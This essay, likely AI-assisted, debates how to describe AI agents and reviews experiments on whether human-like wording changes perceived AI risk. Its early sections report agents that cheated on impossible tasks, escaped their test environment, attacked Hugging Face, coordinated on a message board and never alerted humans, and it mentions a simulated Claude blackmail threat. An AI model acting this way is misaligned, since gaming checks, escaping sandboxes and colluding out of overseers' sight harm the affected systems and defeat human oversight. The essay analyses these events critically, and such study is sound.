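Describing the agents as having intentions fits the details well. Cotra says that the agents would take the risk only when it brought the others a large benefit, and that several considered it and declined. Rao adds that agents looking for volunteers approached those that had little of their budget left and so had the least to lose. A purely mechanical account could also explain these facts, but it would need a separate rule for each. Still, these explanations all came after the event, and nobody had written down predictions beforehand.

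There is also good evidence for the mechanical description. Cotra mentions that OpenAI gave another agent a biology task that was impossible because a necessary tool was missing or broken, and that this agent also cheated and left its test environment. So the impossibility of a task seems to matter more than its subject. OpenAI's report also indicates that earlier training had rewarded some of the same behaviour. But Cotra points out that training can't have rewarded the whole plan, since the agents had never attacked Hugging Face before and they prepared several backup plans. She compares them to people, who have both instincts and a general ability to plan. The obvious experiment would be to rerun the test with different impossible tasks, but OpenAI has shut down the main model involved.

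Agents set up the first message board during training. OpenAI wiped it around July 4 while repairing something else, without realising what it was, and agents in the next test had built a new one by July 8. These events are a small test of both descriptions. Someone who thought of the first board as a fault would have considered the problem fixed, while someone who thought that the agents wanted help with impossible tasks would have expected another attempt. So would someone who knew that training may have rewarded the use of such boards.

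The organisational description explains why nobody stopped the agents sooner. It is also the most useful of the three to a regulator, who can require a company to monitor its tests but can't give orders to an agent. It is much less informative about the agents, because the same faulty tasks and missed warnings could have led to a thousand agents giving up, or to one escaping alone.

These descriptions are mostly compatible, though a headline may have room for only one. Rewards in training can give agents a goal, and careless supervision can let them act on it. A company that acted on only one description would still make mistakes. For example, better isolation would have kept these agents away from Hugging Face but left them just as ready to cheat.

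### Where the human picture failed

A person who imagined 1,200 human contestants would have expected at least one of them to report the others. According to the METR and Redwood report, many agents noted that what was happening was unethical, but none tried to alert a human. Patel had made the same wrong prediction a few weeks before his essay, when he argued on his podcast that an AI conspiracy would collapse as soon as one member told somebody.

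Patel now thinks he underestimated how alike the agents are. They ran on the same model with nearly the same instructions, so he says it was "like one guy, really". Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* reports that about 95% of the agents involved came from a single internal model. Joint training could also make agents far more cooperative than people, and Patel thinks ants are a better comparison for that cooperation.

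Human motives were also a poor guide to what was at stake for the agents. Patel had not understood why anything would commit a serious crime to avoid a bad score, because a sensible person would accept the score. Training had given these agents little reason to value anything but the score. Human burglars usually think about the police, but Cotra says the agents barely thought about what humans might do, although the same models can give users thoughtful advice about their mothers.

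In each of these cases the prediction failed because it assumed that the agent's goals were human ones. Goedecke's advice to treat agents as broadly human-like is therefore riskier than Dennett's, which allows whatever goals best fit the behaviour. The description "It will do almost anything to pass, and so will its copies" also attributes a goal to the agent, but it is more accurate than "guys living in computers".

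### The agents' words and the narrators' words

Patel defends his wording by pointing out that the agents called themselves a "collective". Much of his vocabulary came from them, but a lot of it did not.

| Words the agents used | Words that narrators added |
|---|---|
| collective, swarm, peers | civilization, hive mind |
| sacrifice, altruistic, permadeath | brave comrades, kamikaze, suicide |
| coordinator | Philip of Macedon, Alexander the Great |
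| poisoned (of an agent that had seen a forbidden answer) | giddy, delighted |

Other writers added their own words. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that the agents "conspired". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, calls their behaviour a kind of "selflessness" that makes them a scary foe. "Selflessness" is close to "altruistic", a word the agents used, but Olson points out that neither of the two reports contains the word "civilizations".

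The right-hand column is easier to criticise, because each word brings in things that nobody observed. Rao compares Patel to Walter Mitty, the daydreamer in James Thurber's story, who passes a hospital and at once becomes a great surgeon. Information really did pass from one group of agents to the next, somewhat as it does between generations. Once a reader has accepted the comparison with a civilization, however, loyalty, ambition and mourning seem to come with it. Gentner would call these candidate inferences that nobody has checked. (Rao labels his essay AI-assisted, so at least one party to the dispute may have had an interest.)

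The agents' own words don't settle how to describe the break-in either. Human writing includes many stories of soldiers and martyrs, so a model trained on it will probably describe a costly act for a group as a sacrifice, whether or not anything in the model resembles a martyr's state of mind. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) argues that the message board looked eerily like people talking because the models, which work in mathematics, use English due to a quirk in how people build them.

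The agents' words also fit more than one motive. In one message that Patel quotes as evidence of sacrifice, the agent calls helping the others altruistic, but in another the agent concludes that it should obey the collective. Obedience calls for a different remedy than altruism, since stopping whoever gives the orders may be enough. Patel's clearest example of sacrifice is ambiguous too. The agent still had budget to lose, but it also reasoned that an earlier error had lowered the value of its own attempt.

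An AI model's written reasoning, its "chain of thought", omits most of the computation that produces it. The text still matters, because the model reads what it has written and continues from there. Rao describes an agent that had recognised an attack on Hugging Face as unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted the word "GO", and the first took this as authorisation and went ahead. No human had authorised the attack, but the word "authorisation" seems to have changed what the agent did. Rao proposes testing such cases by altering the written reasoning, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

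The agents also badly misunderstood their own situation. The scorer checked only whether they had the right answer, so the cheats would have passed within hours, and the sacrifices achieved nothing. Since the agents were so wrong about a scorer they had studied for days, their accounts of their own motives may also be unreliable.

Finally, readers see only a selection of the messages. There were more than 70,000, too many for METR's staff to read in the time they had, so they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents. METR warned that these analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying, which may have favoured anecdotes that made the agents under study look more impressive or better coordinated than they were. A reporter who wants to use the word "sacrifice" can put it in quotation marks and attribute it to an agent's log.

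## Experiments on whether wording changes how dangerous AI seems

Both sides of the argument over Patel's essay assumed that wording changes what readers believe. Framing experiments can test this assumption, and psychologists had been running them on the subject of crime long before anyone argued about AI agents.

### Crime as a beast and crime as a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, asked people how a city should deal with its crime problem. Some read that crime was a beast preying on the city, and others read that it was a virus infecting the city. Readers of the beast version were more likely to want extra police and prison sentences, while readers of the virus version were more likely to favour social reform. Gentner's theory predicts this, since people catch and cage a beast but look for the source of an infection.

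The researchers reported that a single metaphor could shift opinion by more than the existing gap between Democrats and Republicans. Readers didn't notice its influence and explained their answers by pointing to information in the text that seemed more solid, often the numbers.

In the first study, participants came up with their own solutions to crime. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), Thibodeau and Boroditsky had people choose from a list instead, and again reported that the metaphor affected their answers. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers argued that the design of the second study left room for other explanations. They ran four experiments, and in two of them they asked for people's preferences both before and after the reading. They found no effect of the metaphor. Support for enforcement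 rose after people read about crime, whichever version they had read.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that public opinion on crime had shifted in the meantime, but that the metaphors still influenced people's reasoning. A later reanalysis of the data from the four critical experiments also found metaphor effects. Since researchers disagree about whether the same data show an effect, any effect is probably not large, and the comparison with party politics seems to overstate it.

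Even a large effect would be weak evidence about fear of AI, because the experiments measured which remedy people preferred, not how dangerous they thought crime was. They also compared crime to a beast or a virus, both of which are dangerous and neither of which is a tool. The crime studies give some support to the idea that a comparison can suggest a remedy, as the dog and the employee did in the case of the deleted files, but they don't show that it changes how worried people are.

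### Two versions of the same reading

In 2026 four researchers tested the effect of human-like wording about AI much more directly. They recruited 815 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and excluded anyone who had a computing degree or had taken a course on AI. Participants filled in one survey before and another after reading three articles, which totaled seven or eight pages. The researchers used nine comprehension questions to exclude people who had not understood the articles.

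Two of the five packets were about large language models. Both contained an explainer from the internet company Cloudflare, a magazine feature on how poorly researchers understand these models, and OpenAI's announcement of its o1-preview model. One packet used human-like wording throughout and the other avoided it. Two more packets, matched in the same way, were about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products, and the fifth contained warnings of catastrophe.

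To make a text less human-like, the researchers replaced the verb, described the AI as an instrument instead of the doer, or did both. For example, "AI is crafting content" becomes "AI is being used to produce content", "thinks about" a problem becomes "processes" it, and "answers" becomes "outputs an answer". They also changed the name of the recommendation software, because "recommender system" sounds a little more like somebody who recommends things. These edits are close to those Bender and Inie recommend to writers, so the experiment also tests whether their advice has an immediate effect on the public.

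The survey questions fell into five groups:

- who is responsible when AI contributes to a harm
- whether people may lose control of AI
- whether AI will replace doctors, teachers, other experts and human company
- how far testing can make AI safe
- whether AI is good or bad for society

The researchers calculated thirteen outcomes from these. They didn't directly ask how dangerous AI is, but their questions about control, safety testing and society come fairly close.

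### How strong the evidence for "no effect" is

A nonsignificant result on an ordinary significance test doesn't show that wording makes no difference, because a small or careless study can easily miss a real effect. The researchers therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results. One hypothesis was that wording makes no difference. The other was that it makes some difference, in either direction, with modest effects more likely than huge ones.

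A Bayes factor of 7 in favour of "no difference" means the results were seven times as probable if there was no difference as if there was one. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely before the experiment should now put the chance of no difference at about 88%. By convention, a factor below 3 counts as inconclusive and one above 10 as strong evidence.

When the researchers pooled the two subjects, the data favoured no difference on twelve of the thirteen outcomes, by factors between 3.8 and 9.2. The factor was 7.1 for loss of control, 8.0 for safety testing and 8.2 for AI's effect on society. The result was inconclusive for the remaining outcome, whether AI will one day manage children's education as well as human teachers do.

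This is the best evidence so far that human-like verbs don't frighten people much, but it is weaker than the pooled figures suggest. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no difference on only seven outcomes, and loss of control was not one of them. Relative to where they started, people who read the human-like packet about language models ended up 0.12 points more worried about loss of control, on a five-point scale, than people who read the plain one. For recommendation systems, the difference was 0.06 points in the other direction. Both differences are small enough to be chance. But averaging them nearly cancels them out, and an average that includes recommendation systems isn't much use to someone deciding how to write about chatbots.

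The Bayes factors also depend on the effect size assumed under the second hypothesis. The researchers assumed a typical effect of half a point on the five-point scales. When they repeated the calculation with effects half as large, only two of the thirteen outcomes for language models still counted as evidence for no difference. They describe their results as generally consistent across these settings, which is true in that no setting produced evidence that wording matters. But the experiment is much better at ruling out a large effect than a small one, and the researchers say their sample may have been too small to detect a small effect.

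Nearly nine in ten participants had also used a chatbot before. They therefore differed from the people whom comparisons are argued to influence most, those with no picture of how AI works, who are getting harder to find.

### The packet that warned of catastrophe

The fifth packet, which the researchers called "Doomsday", contained an overview of catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety, a New York Times report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of a simulation in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Only 97 people read it, but their views changed a good deal. The Bayes factor in favour of a change was about 37 for confidence in safety testing and 147,324 for views on AI's effect on society.

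The table gives the average change between the two surveys on three of the five-point scales. A minus sign means less fear of losing control, less confidence in testing, or a less favourable view of AI's effect on society.

| Packet | Fear of losing control | Confidence in safety testing | View of AI's effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plain | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
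| Recommendation systems, human-like | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Warnings of catastrophe | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

The first column shows that people's fear of losing control of AI fell slightly after they read that it might escape human control. The researchers classed this result as inconclusive, but the fear probably fell because the questions changed. The first survey asked whether AI can influence people's opinions and whether people may come to rely on it too much, which are easy claims to agree with. The second asked whether people may one day be unable to turn AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but least among those who had read the warnings.

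So the warnings may well have made people more afraid of losing control than they would otherwise have been. The researchers did not test this, because they compared the warning group only with its own earlier answers. A proper test would also have to account for the effects of the other packets, since an article about film recommendations may itself reduce fear.

The questions about safety testing also changed between the surveys, but confidence in testing fell in this group while it rose in the other four, so the effect on confidence is probably real. The result on society is the most trustworthy of the three because that question was the same both times.

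The warning packet is useful mainly because it shows that a single reading session can change people's minds. Without it, the results could be explained by participants skimming the articles and giving the same answers whatever they read. The researchers conclude that what a text says may matter more than its style.

That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment can't fully support it, because no group read a plainly worded version of the warning packet. An article about Claude's attempt at blackmail presents the AI as an agent with a motive and a victim, and that framing may have caused some of the alarm. To find out, the researchers would have needed another group to read the same facts, but with the model described as having "output text containing a threat". Human-like wording may also matter more in an alarming story than in a dull one, where replacing "producing" with "crafting"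 seems unlikely to worry anyone.

The researchers also tested whether people pick up human-like language from what they read. Before and after the reading, participants described a picture of a conversation with a chatbot, and an AI model counted the human-like phrases in their descriptions. Reading about language models in human-like terms did not increase participants' use of such phrases more than reading the plain version did. The Bayes factor for no difference was 18, the experiment's strongest evidence for no effect.

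The paper reports "strong evidence" that readers of the warnings used more human-like phrases afterwards, but the Bayes factor it gives is 2.671, which is inconclusive by the paper's own standard. The decimal point may be a misprinted comma, since 2,671 would be strong evidence. However, the other factors in that passage also have three decimal places, so the number may be right and the word "strong" wrong. Until this is corrected, the finding is too uncertain to rely on. The two pictures also differed, and the second may have prompted more human-like descriptions on its own.

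### Which of two products to trust

In 2024, Inie and colleagues tested the concern that human-like descriptions lead people to misplace their trust in AI. Their study had 954 participants, most of them from South Africa and the United Kingdom. The researchers invented sixteen AI products and paired them by type, such as two tutors or two drones. For each pair, participants read a human-like description of one product and a plain description of the other, then chose the one they would trust more. The researchers randomly chose which product got the human-like description.

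When people imagined using the products themselves, they chose the one with human-like wording in 2,544 of 4,985 cases, or 51%, which is well within what chance would produce. If the wording inspired trust, they would have chosen that product clearly more than half the time.

Some products were exceptions, and at first the kind of wording seemed to explain why. In the first of two studies, words that describe a thinker, such as "know" and "believe", made people more willing to trust a personal assistant and a recommendation system. In the second study, the researchers used the thinking words for other products and described these two with words about agency. People still preferred human-like wording for the same two products, and not for the products now described with thinking words. They may not mind a human-like description of an assistant because "assistant" is already a human job title.

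In the first study, people trusted drones more when they were described plainly rather than in human-like terms. This difference did not reappear in the second study, which used a different kind of human-like wording. With so many products and categories to compare, a few results like this would turn up by chance.

In optional comments, many participants said they distrusted both products and picked the one that could do less damage, such as a system that suggests hobbies over one that handles money. A few misunderstood the plain descriptions. One trusted an email assistant more than "any AI" because it was described as running on "automatic pattern matching", the researchers' replacement for "artificial intelligence". Another thought a legal program would be more accurate because it didn't use neural networks, but the researchers had only removed the mention of them from its description.

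These comments come from a handful of people, but they suggest that functional wording can obscure the fact that a product is AI, which readers who are wary of AI need to know. If a company described its chatbot as "automatic pattern matching", critics would accuse it, with some justification, of hiding something.

People can also trust a product and still consider it dangerous, as with a chainsaw they trust to cut wood. The participants had to choose one product even if both alarmed them.

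### Precise machines and warm ones

Two German experiments varied the wording and the warning separately, which the American researchers had not done. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (2026), Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger had 862 people read a news article about a chatbot that answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Half the articles emphasised progress and half emphasised risk, including uncertainty and the problem of accountability. Within each half, the articles described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, precise and objective, or neither.

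In the article about risk, the machine-like description raised trust by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale compared with no description. It produced no such gain in the article about progress. The human-like description raised trust by 0.28 points in the risk article, but this effect was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The researchers had instead predicted that both descriptions would raise trust most in the article about progress. They now suggest that such descriptions reassure people who have just read about risks and are redundant for everyone else.

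This is some evidence that describing AI as machine-like calms people, as critics of the tool comparison fear. But "precise" and "objective" are also compliments. A text that called the chatbot a crude statistical program would have been just as machine-like, and might well have lowered trust. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of machine-like language from the effect of praise.

The second experiment, with 868 people, partly tested the effect of a chatbot's design. Participants read an optimistic or a worrying article about AI and labour shortages, then talked to a chatbot about devices that connect brains to computers. The chatbot was either "Kai", which had a human face and a friendly manner, or "InfoBot", which had a picture of a chip and kept to the facts. People felt a stronger personal connection with Kai, by about half a point, but they didn't trust it more overall.

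Silva Luna and colleagues measured fear right after participants read an article, and those who had read about risks were more afraid. This fear lowered their trust in the chatbot by only about a twentieth of a point on the seven-point scale. In the first experiment, fear did not explain the difference between the two articles' effects. So a warning can frighten readers, but their fear may hardly affect how they judge the next AI system they use.

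The answers warrant some caution because many participants seem to have clicked through quickly. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same response throughout more than one block of questions, but this would have removed about three quarters of the participants. They sensibly relaxed the rule to five blocks before looking at the results.

Both German experiments provide evidence on the prediction that inexperienced people are the easiest to sway. The researchers combined each person's attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and use of it into one score. People with higher scores trusted AI much more, but the framing and the descriptions affected them about as much as people with lower scores. Inie and colleagues likewise found no link between computer knowledge and a preference for human-like descriptions. The prediction may still hold for people who have barely heard of AI,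 but the evidence so far is against it.

### Frankenstein's monster without the monster

Researchers who study news coverage use the term "Pandora's box" frame, or sometimes "Frankenstein's monster" frame, for stories in which a technology gets out of control and causes disaster. The second name suggests the kind of creature comparison that Jack Clark recommends, so experiments on this frame would seem to show whether such comparisons change how dangerous people think AI is.

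*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest experiment, a survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group then read that AI can make people safer and improve lives, and a second read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both statements and a fourth read neither. Participants then said whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it, and banning it.

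Participants read a plain warning that mentioned no creature or box. They never saw the name "Frankenstein's monster", which researchers use among themselves for the theme.

The experiment found a small difference in support for AI between people who had read the hopeful statement and those who had read the warning. On a scale from 0 to 4, support averaged 2.59 in the first group and 2.41 in the second. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read the hopeful statement would be more supportive about 55% of the time. Neither average differed reliably from the 2.50 among people who had read no statement.

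Bingaman and colleagues also showed some participants pictures, which come closer to a creature comparison than the text does. One group saw a Terminator robot, the logo of Skynet (the system that commands it) and Ultron, a murderous robot from a Marvel film. Another saw two real, friendly-looking robots, and a third saw an Amazon speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri. On their own, the pictures made no difference to support for AI. This result counts surprisingly strongly against the idea that monsters turn people against AI, because a Terminator is about as frightening a picture of AI as anyone could choose.

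Pictures and text did have an effect in combination. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the warning and saw the film robots, and highest, at 2.70, among those who read the hopeful statement beside the Amazon and Siri pictures. But the gap between the highest and lowest of sixteen combinations can look large even when the effect is small, and the researchers describe the combined effect as small. They suggest that people may not know what to conclude from a picture of a film robot without accompanying text.

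Support also differs from perceived danger, because someone who considers AI very dangerous may want more public money for research for that very reason. All participants, including the group given no further statement, read a definition that described AI as computers "being able to think for themselves", so no group started from a purely mechanical description.

An earlier experiment did measure worry and perceived safety. For *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis at the University of Delaware, Obozintsev (2018) gave students whole news articles with a hopeful frame, a Pandora's box frame, both or neither. The only discernible effect was that students who read the article with both frames felt more positive emotions. The Pandora's box frame had no discernible effect on how worried students were or how safe they thought AI was.

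Obozintsev suggests that raising people's fears about AI and then answering them may be a good way to promote it. The result is weak evidence for advertisers to act on, because it comes from students at one university and was the only effect she found among the many she tested for. In their written answers, participants referred to threatening computers and killer robots from films. Their familiarity with the idea of dangerous AI may help explain why the warning had so little effect.

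### The comparison that nobody seems to have tested

No published experiment appears to have told one group that AI is like a creature and another that it is like a tool, and then asked both how dangerous AI is. The FrameWorks tests used metaphors, but none that compared AI to a creature. Other experiments described an AI as autonomous or sentient without comparing it to anything. The claim that Clark's comparison to a creature frightens people more than Altman's comparison to a tool is therefore untested, although it matters a good deal to the charge of fear-mongering.

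The experiment would be fairly simple. Participants could all read the same account of the deleted files, except for one sentence. One group would read that the system was like an animal that had slipped its leash, another that it was like a machine with a faulty switch, and a third would read the account without either comparison. All participants would then rate how dangerous such systems are and how likely the same thing is to happen again, and say whether they would leave the system unattended. The last question matters because defenders of the creature comparison want it to change what people do, and someone can be more careful without being more afraid.

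The researchers would need to compare AI with a gentle animal and a dangerous tool, such as a sheepdog and a chainsaw, as well as with a tiger and a hammer. With only the tiger and the hammer, readers of the tiger version might be more frightened simply because tigers are more dangerous than hammers. If the chainsaw alarmed people as much as the tiger, and the sheepdog as little as the hammer, then their reactions would depend on how dangerous the thing in the comparison was, not on whether it was alive.

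The experiment would need roughly 540 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between Bingaman's hopeful and worrying statements. Fewer than 180 people read each of the packets about language models. Testing four comparisons, plus a group that reads none, would take about 2,700 people, which is expensive for a psychology department but not for an AI company.

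An experiment on wording should also last longer than one sitting. People hear about AI from many sources over years, and an effect too small to detect after seven pages might build up, or wear off by the next morning. Researchers could send participants a short article each week for two months, always using the same comparison, and question them again some weeks after the last article.

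## Which suggested traits make AI seem threatening or safe

Comparing AI to a creature suggests that it acts by itself, may feel things, and may mean well or badly. Researchers don't seem to have compared the effects of calling AI a creature and calling it a tool yet, but they have tested some of these traits separately by telling people outright that an AI has them.

Their results help explain how human-like language could make people trust AI too much, as Bender and Inie fear, and also make it sound too threatening, as Davis argues. Some human traits may reassure people while others alarm them, or people may react differently to the same trait. People can also trust and fear different things about AI. For example, a man may follow a chatbot's advice about his pension while worrying that AI will put his daughter out of work.

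### An assistant that turns itself on

Pauketat and colleagues tested the effects of autonomy and sentience in four experiments with 2,702 American adults, and recorded their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information.

Before the experiments, the researchers asked a separate group of people what "autonomy" and "sentience" mean. People associated autonomy with independence and making one's own choices, and sentience with emotions, awareness, pain and pleasure. Free will came up for both words, so the ideas overlap in ordinary speech.

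The autonomous Corion can turn itself on at any time and acts independently of others. When a breeze cools the room, it turns itself on, stops doing maths and reads about wind and heat instead. The Corion without autonomy stays off until someone needs a calculation. The sentient Corion feels "intense pleasure" at the breeze and stays content for a long time, while the one without sentience feels nothing. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues had stopped.

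Participants then rated statements about AI in general on a seven-point scale. Three statements were about harm, such as the claim that robots and AIs may be harmful to future generations, and three were about support for bans on advanced AI.

The table gives the effects on perceived harm as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of answers within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. The figures for experiments 3 and 4 are approximate conversions from another statistic.

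| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy and perceived harm | Sentience and perceived harm | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | not tested | No effect of autonomy |
| 2 | 256 | not tested | 0.32 | Sentience raised it |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | no reliable effect | Sentience lowered it; no effect of autonomy |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | no reliable effect | No effect of either |

Autonomy made AI seem slightly more harmful in all three experiments. In the largest, a randomly chosen participant who had read about an autonomous Corion would see more harm in AI than one who had read about a non-autonomous one about 53% of the time. Participants clearly noticed the description, which raised their rating of Corion's autonomy from 12 to 75 out of 100 in experiment 1.

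Alarm may explain only part of even this small effect. In the three experiments on autonomy, every version of the text said whether Corion was autonomous, so the researchers compared an assistant that does as it likes with one that can never switch itself on. The second can do less on its own than most software, and some of the difference may come from people finding that reassuring. The autonomous version also combines several traits that might worry people: it acts without instructions, it changes its own goals, and it does so for a reason few people would have predicted. The experiments can't show which of these matters most.

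These descriptions also differ from the edits in the experiment with 815 Americans, which changed verbs and had no clear effect on views of AI. Replacing "processes" with "thinks about" gives people no new information about what a system can do. "It changes its own goals" is a factual claim about a product, and a person who believes it has a reason to be more careful. A comparison with a creature probably falls between the two, since it implies independence without stating it.

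### Why feelings had a less consistent effect

Sentience raised perceived harm in experiment 2 slightly more than autonomy had in experiment 1, but this effect disappeared in experiment 3. Pauketat and colleagues first wondered whether labelling the two traits had confused people, so they removed the labels for experiment 4. The effect did not return.

Their other explanation seems better. The text in experiment 2 didn't mention autonomy, and people who read that Corion had feelings assumed it was also more independent. They rated its autonomy about 37 points higher, out of 100, than people who read that it had no feelings. In the last two experiments, the text stated whether Corion was autonomous, which left much less to assume. The effect of sentience on perceived autonomy fell from 1.64 to a little over 0.4, and its effect on perceived harm disappeared. People may therefore have been reacting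 to independence in experiment 2 as well. The researchers also suggest that news about AI changed after the release of ChatGPT, and the experiments can't rule out that this affected the results.

Sentience can have more influence than autonomy overall but less influence on fear. The paper's meta-analysis, which pools all four experiments, gives sentience an average effect of 0.90 and autonomy one of 0.70. These averages combine 42 effects on seven outcomes, including whether Corion seemed to have a mind, whether AI deserves moral consideration, and whether Corion seemed sentient or autonomous. People who read that Corion has feelings naturally tended to agree that it does. Sentience still had the larger average effect without the ratings of sentience and autonomy, but perceived harm was only one of the five remaining outcomes.

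To explain why independence would worry people more than feelings do, Pauketat and colleagues point to research on the traits that people regard as uniquely human. We share pain and sensation with animals such as chimpanzees and chickens, so a machine that has them doesn't make us less special, whereas many people think of self-government as ours alone. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten make a related argument in *Blurring human-machine distinctions* that robots that look too much like people blur the boundary between the two groups, and so make people worry about the effect of robots on humanity. A simpler explanation is that an assistant with feelings but no independence can't act on them unless somebody turns it on.

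In experiment 1, autonomy also made people more inclined to think that AI deserves decent treatment. This effect was 0.44, larger than autonomy's effect on perceived harm. Agency thus led to some wariness and some sympathy, whereas Gray and colleagues' work on mind perception suggested that agency would lead to blame and wariness, and feelings to sympathy. The story of the unfair boss may have added to the sympathy, because it is easier to feel sorry for someone who has to work late.

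### Robots, and what to ban

According to Pauketat and colleagues' summary of *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017), describing a robot as autonomous made people see more threat to their safety and resources, and to human identity and uniqueness. It also lowered their opinion of robots as a whole and increased their support for halting robotics research.

The two groups of researchers agree about threat but not about policy, since autonomy did not affect support for bans in any of the Corion experiments. The questions they asked may explain the difference. A person who has just read about an unsupervised robot can see why someone might want to stop robotics research. But one of the Corion questions was about a global ban on AI-enhanced humans, which has little to do with an assistant that reads about wind.

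People who saw more harm in AI tended to support bans more, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. But the experiments slightly changed how much harm people saw in AI without changing their support for bans, so frightening people about AI may not make them want to ban it. Both attitudes may depend on something more stable, such as a person's general attitude to technology, or the change in perceived harm may have been too small to affect anything else.

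### What Americans compare AI to

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked people what AI was like, rather than telling them as Pauketat and colleagues did. In each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, they had about 1,000 Americans complete the sentence "AI is like" and give a reason. They kept 11,790 metaphors after removing some that appeared to come from ChatGPT.

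People most often compared AI to a tool or a brain (about 10% each), followed by a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%), a robot (8%) and a computer (7%). Only 2% chose an animal, often a dog in training, and another 2% chose some other form of life, such as a tree. One person compared AI to a tame wolf because it is "really cool but has potential to be dangerous". Geoffrey Hinton has made a similar comparison with a tiger cub.

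When people choose their own comparison, tools are nearly three times as common as animals and plants together. Tools are no longer more common if we also count robots, children, genies and gods as creatures. People also seem quite comfortable with comparisons that fit neither side of the argument between Clark and Altman, such as a library or a mirror.

To score how human-like each metaphor was, the researchers used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would suit the AI in the sentence better than "it". If so, the metaphor counted as human-like. Another program measured warmth by checking whether the metaphor was closer in meaning to a list of warm words or a list of cold ones. The warmth measure works better for averages than for single answers. For example, it gave positive warmth scores to "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief".

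Over the survey period, human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. People increasingly compared AI to a friend, a teacher or an assistant, and less often to a computer or a search engine. The warmth scale runs from −1 to 1, so a small change in a low average can be a large percentage, and the direction of the change is more informative than its size. The survey ended in August 2024, before most people had any experience of AI agents that carry out long tasks, and people may well compare those agents to other things.

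People whose metaphors were warmer or suggested more competence trusted AI more and were more willing to use it. Human-likeness had a weaker link with both. Age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the choice of metaphor and its scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness raised this to 21%.

These findings are correlational. A person who finds a chatbot helpful may start to call it a friend, in which case trust led to the metaphor. Cheng and colleagues say that their data can't show what effect metaphors have on behaviour. Participants gave their metaphor before they were asked about trust, so thinking of a thief may also have made some of them less trusting. They also didn't rate how dangerous AI is. Someone who compares AI to a god probably trusts its answers, but may still be afraid of it.

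In the survey, human-like metaphors did not always go with higher trust. "Thief" is a human-like comparison, and it predicted low trust. Women and non-binary people gave more human-like metaphors than men did, but their metaphors were colder and they trusted AI less. Older people also gave more human-like metaphors than younger people, and they trusted AI more. These differences would be hard to explain if human-likeness by itself made people trust AI, so the kind of human people have in mind seems to matter more.

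### The listener's sense of control

The same human-like description can also have opposite effects on different people. Kim and McGill (2011), in *Gaming with Mr. Slot or Gaming the Slot Machine?*, studied this with a slot machine and with skin cancer. When the researchers presented either one in human terms, people who felt powerless saw more risk in it, while people who felt powerful saw less. According to UPI (2010), one of the studies had participants recall an incident in which they had felt powerful, so the feeling could be temporary.

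A likely reason is that people apply their experience of other people to anything that seems human. Someone who usually gets their way with others may expect to get their way with a humanlike slot machine too. Someone used to taking orders has learned that others can harm them and that they can do little about it, so they may expect the same of the machine.

If the same applies to AI, "AI employee" should sound safer to a manager than to a clerk, because the manager thinks of a person who takes instructions and the clerk thinks of a rival. AI companies could also misjudge how the public will react to a human-like description, since their executives are powerful and may test it on each other before releasing it. But slot machines and tumours are very different from chatbots, so the idea needs to be tested with AI.

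Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, looked for differences between people who know a lot about a subject and people who don't. They had 1,256 people ask a chatbot how to invest their savings and then rate how risky it would be to follow its recommendation. The chatbot had either a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer, went by "David" or a bot number, and wrote either in a friendly style or like a machine. Each person used one of the eight possible combinations, assigned at random.

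The friendly style made the chatbot seem a little more human, by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, but the name made no difference. Trust did not differ between the eight versions, so the experimental part of the study found no direct effect of human-like design on trust.

The paper's conclusions about risk are based on how human each participant found the chatbot, which the researchers measured but could not assign. People who found it more human were more confident in its competence, and those with more confidence saw less risk in its advice. This link was strongest among people who said they knew little about finance and weaker among those who said they knew a lot. Apart from this link, people in the more knowledgeable group who found the chatbot more human tended to see more risk. Reani and colleagues suggest that experts take friendly small talk as a sign of salesmanship, which is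 plausible.

These links are also weak. Across all participants, those who found the chatbot more human saw slightly more risk in its advice, with a correlation of 0.10. According to the abstract, human-likeness lowers perceived risk through two kinds of trust: confidence in the chatbot's competence and an emotional bond with it. But in the paper's regressions, a stronger bond was associated with slightly higher perceived risk. Someone who likes chatbots may rate them as both human-like and competent without either opinion causing the other.

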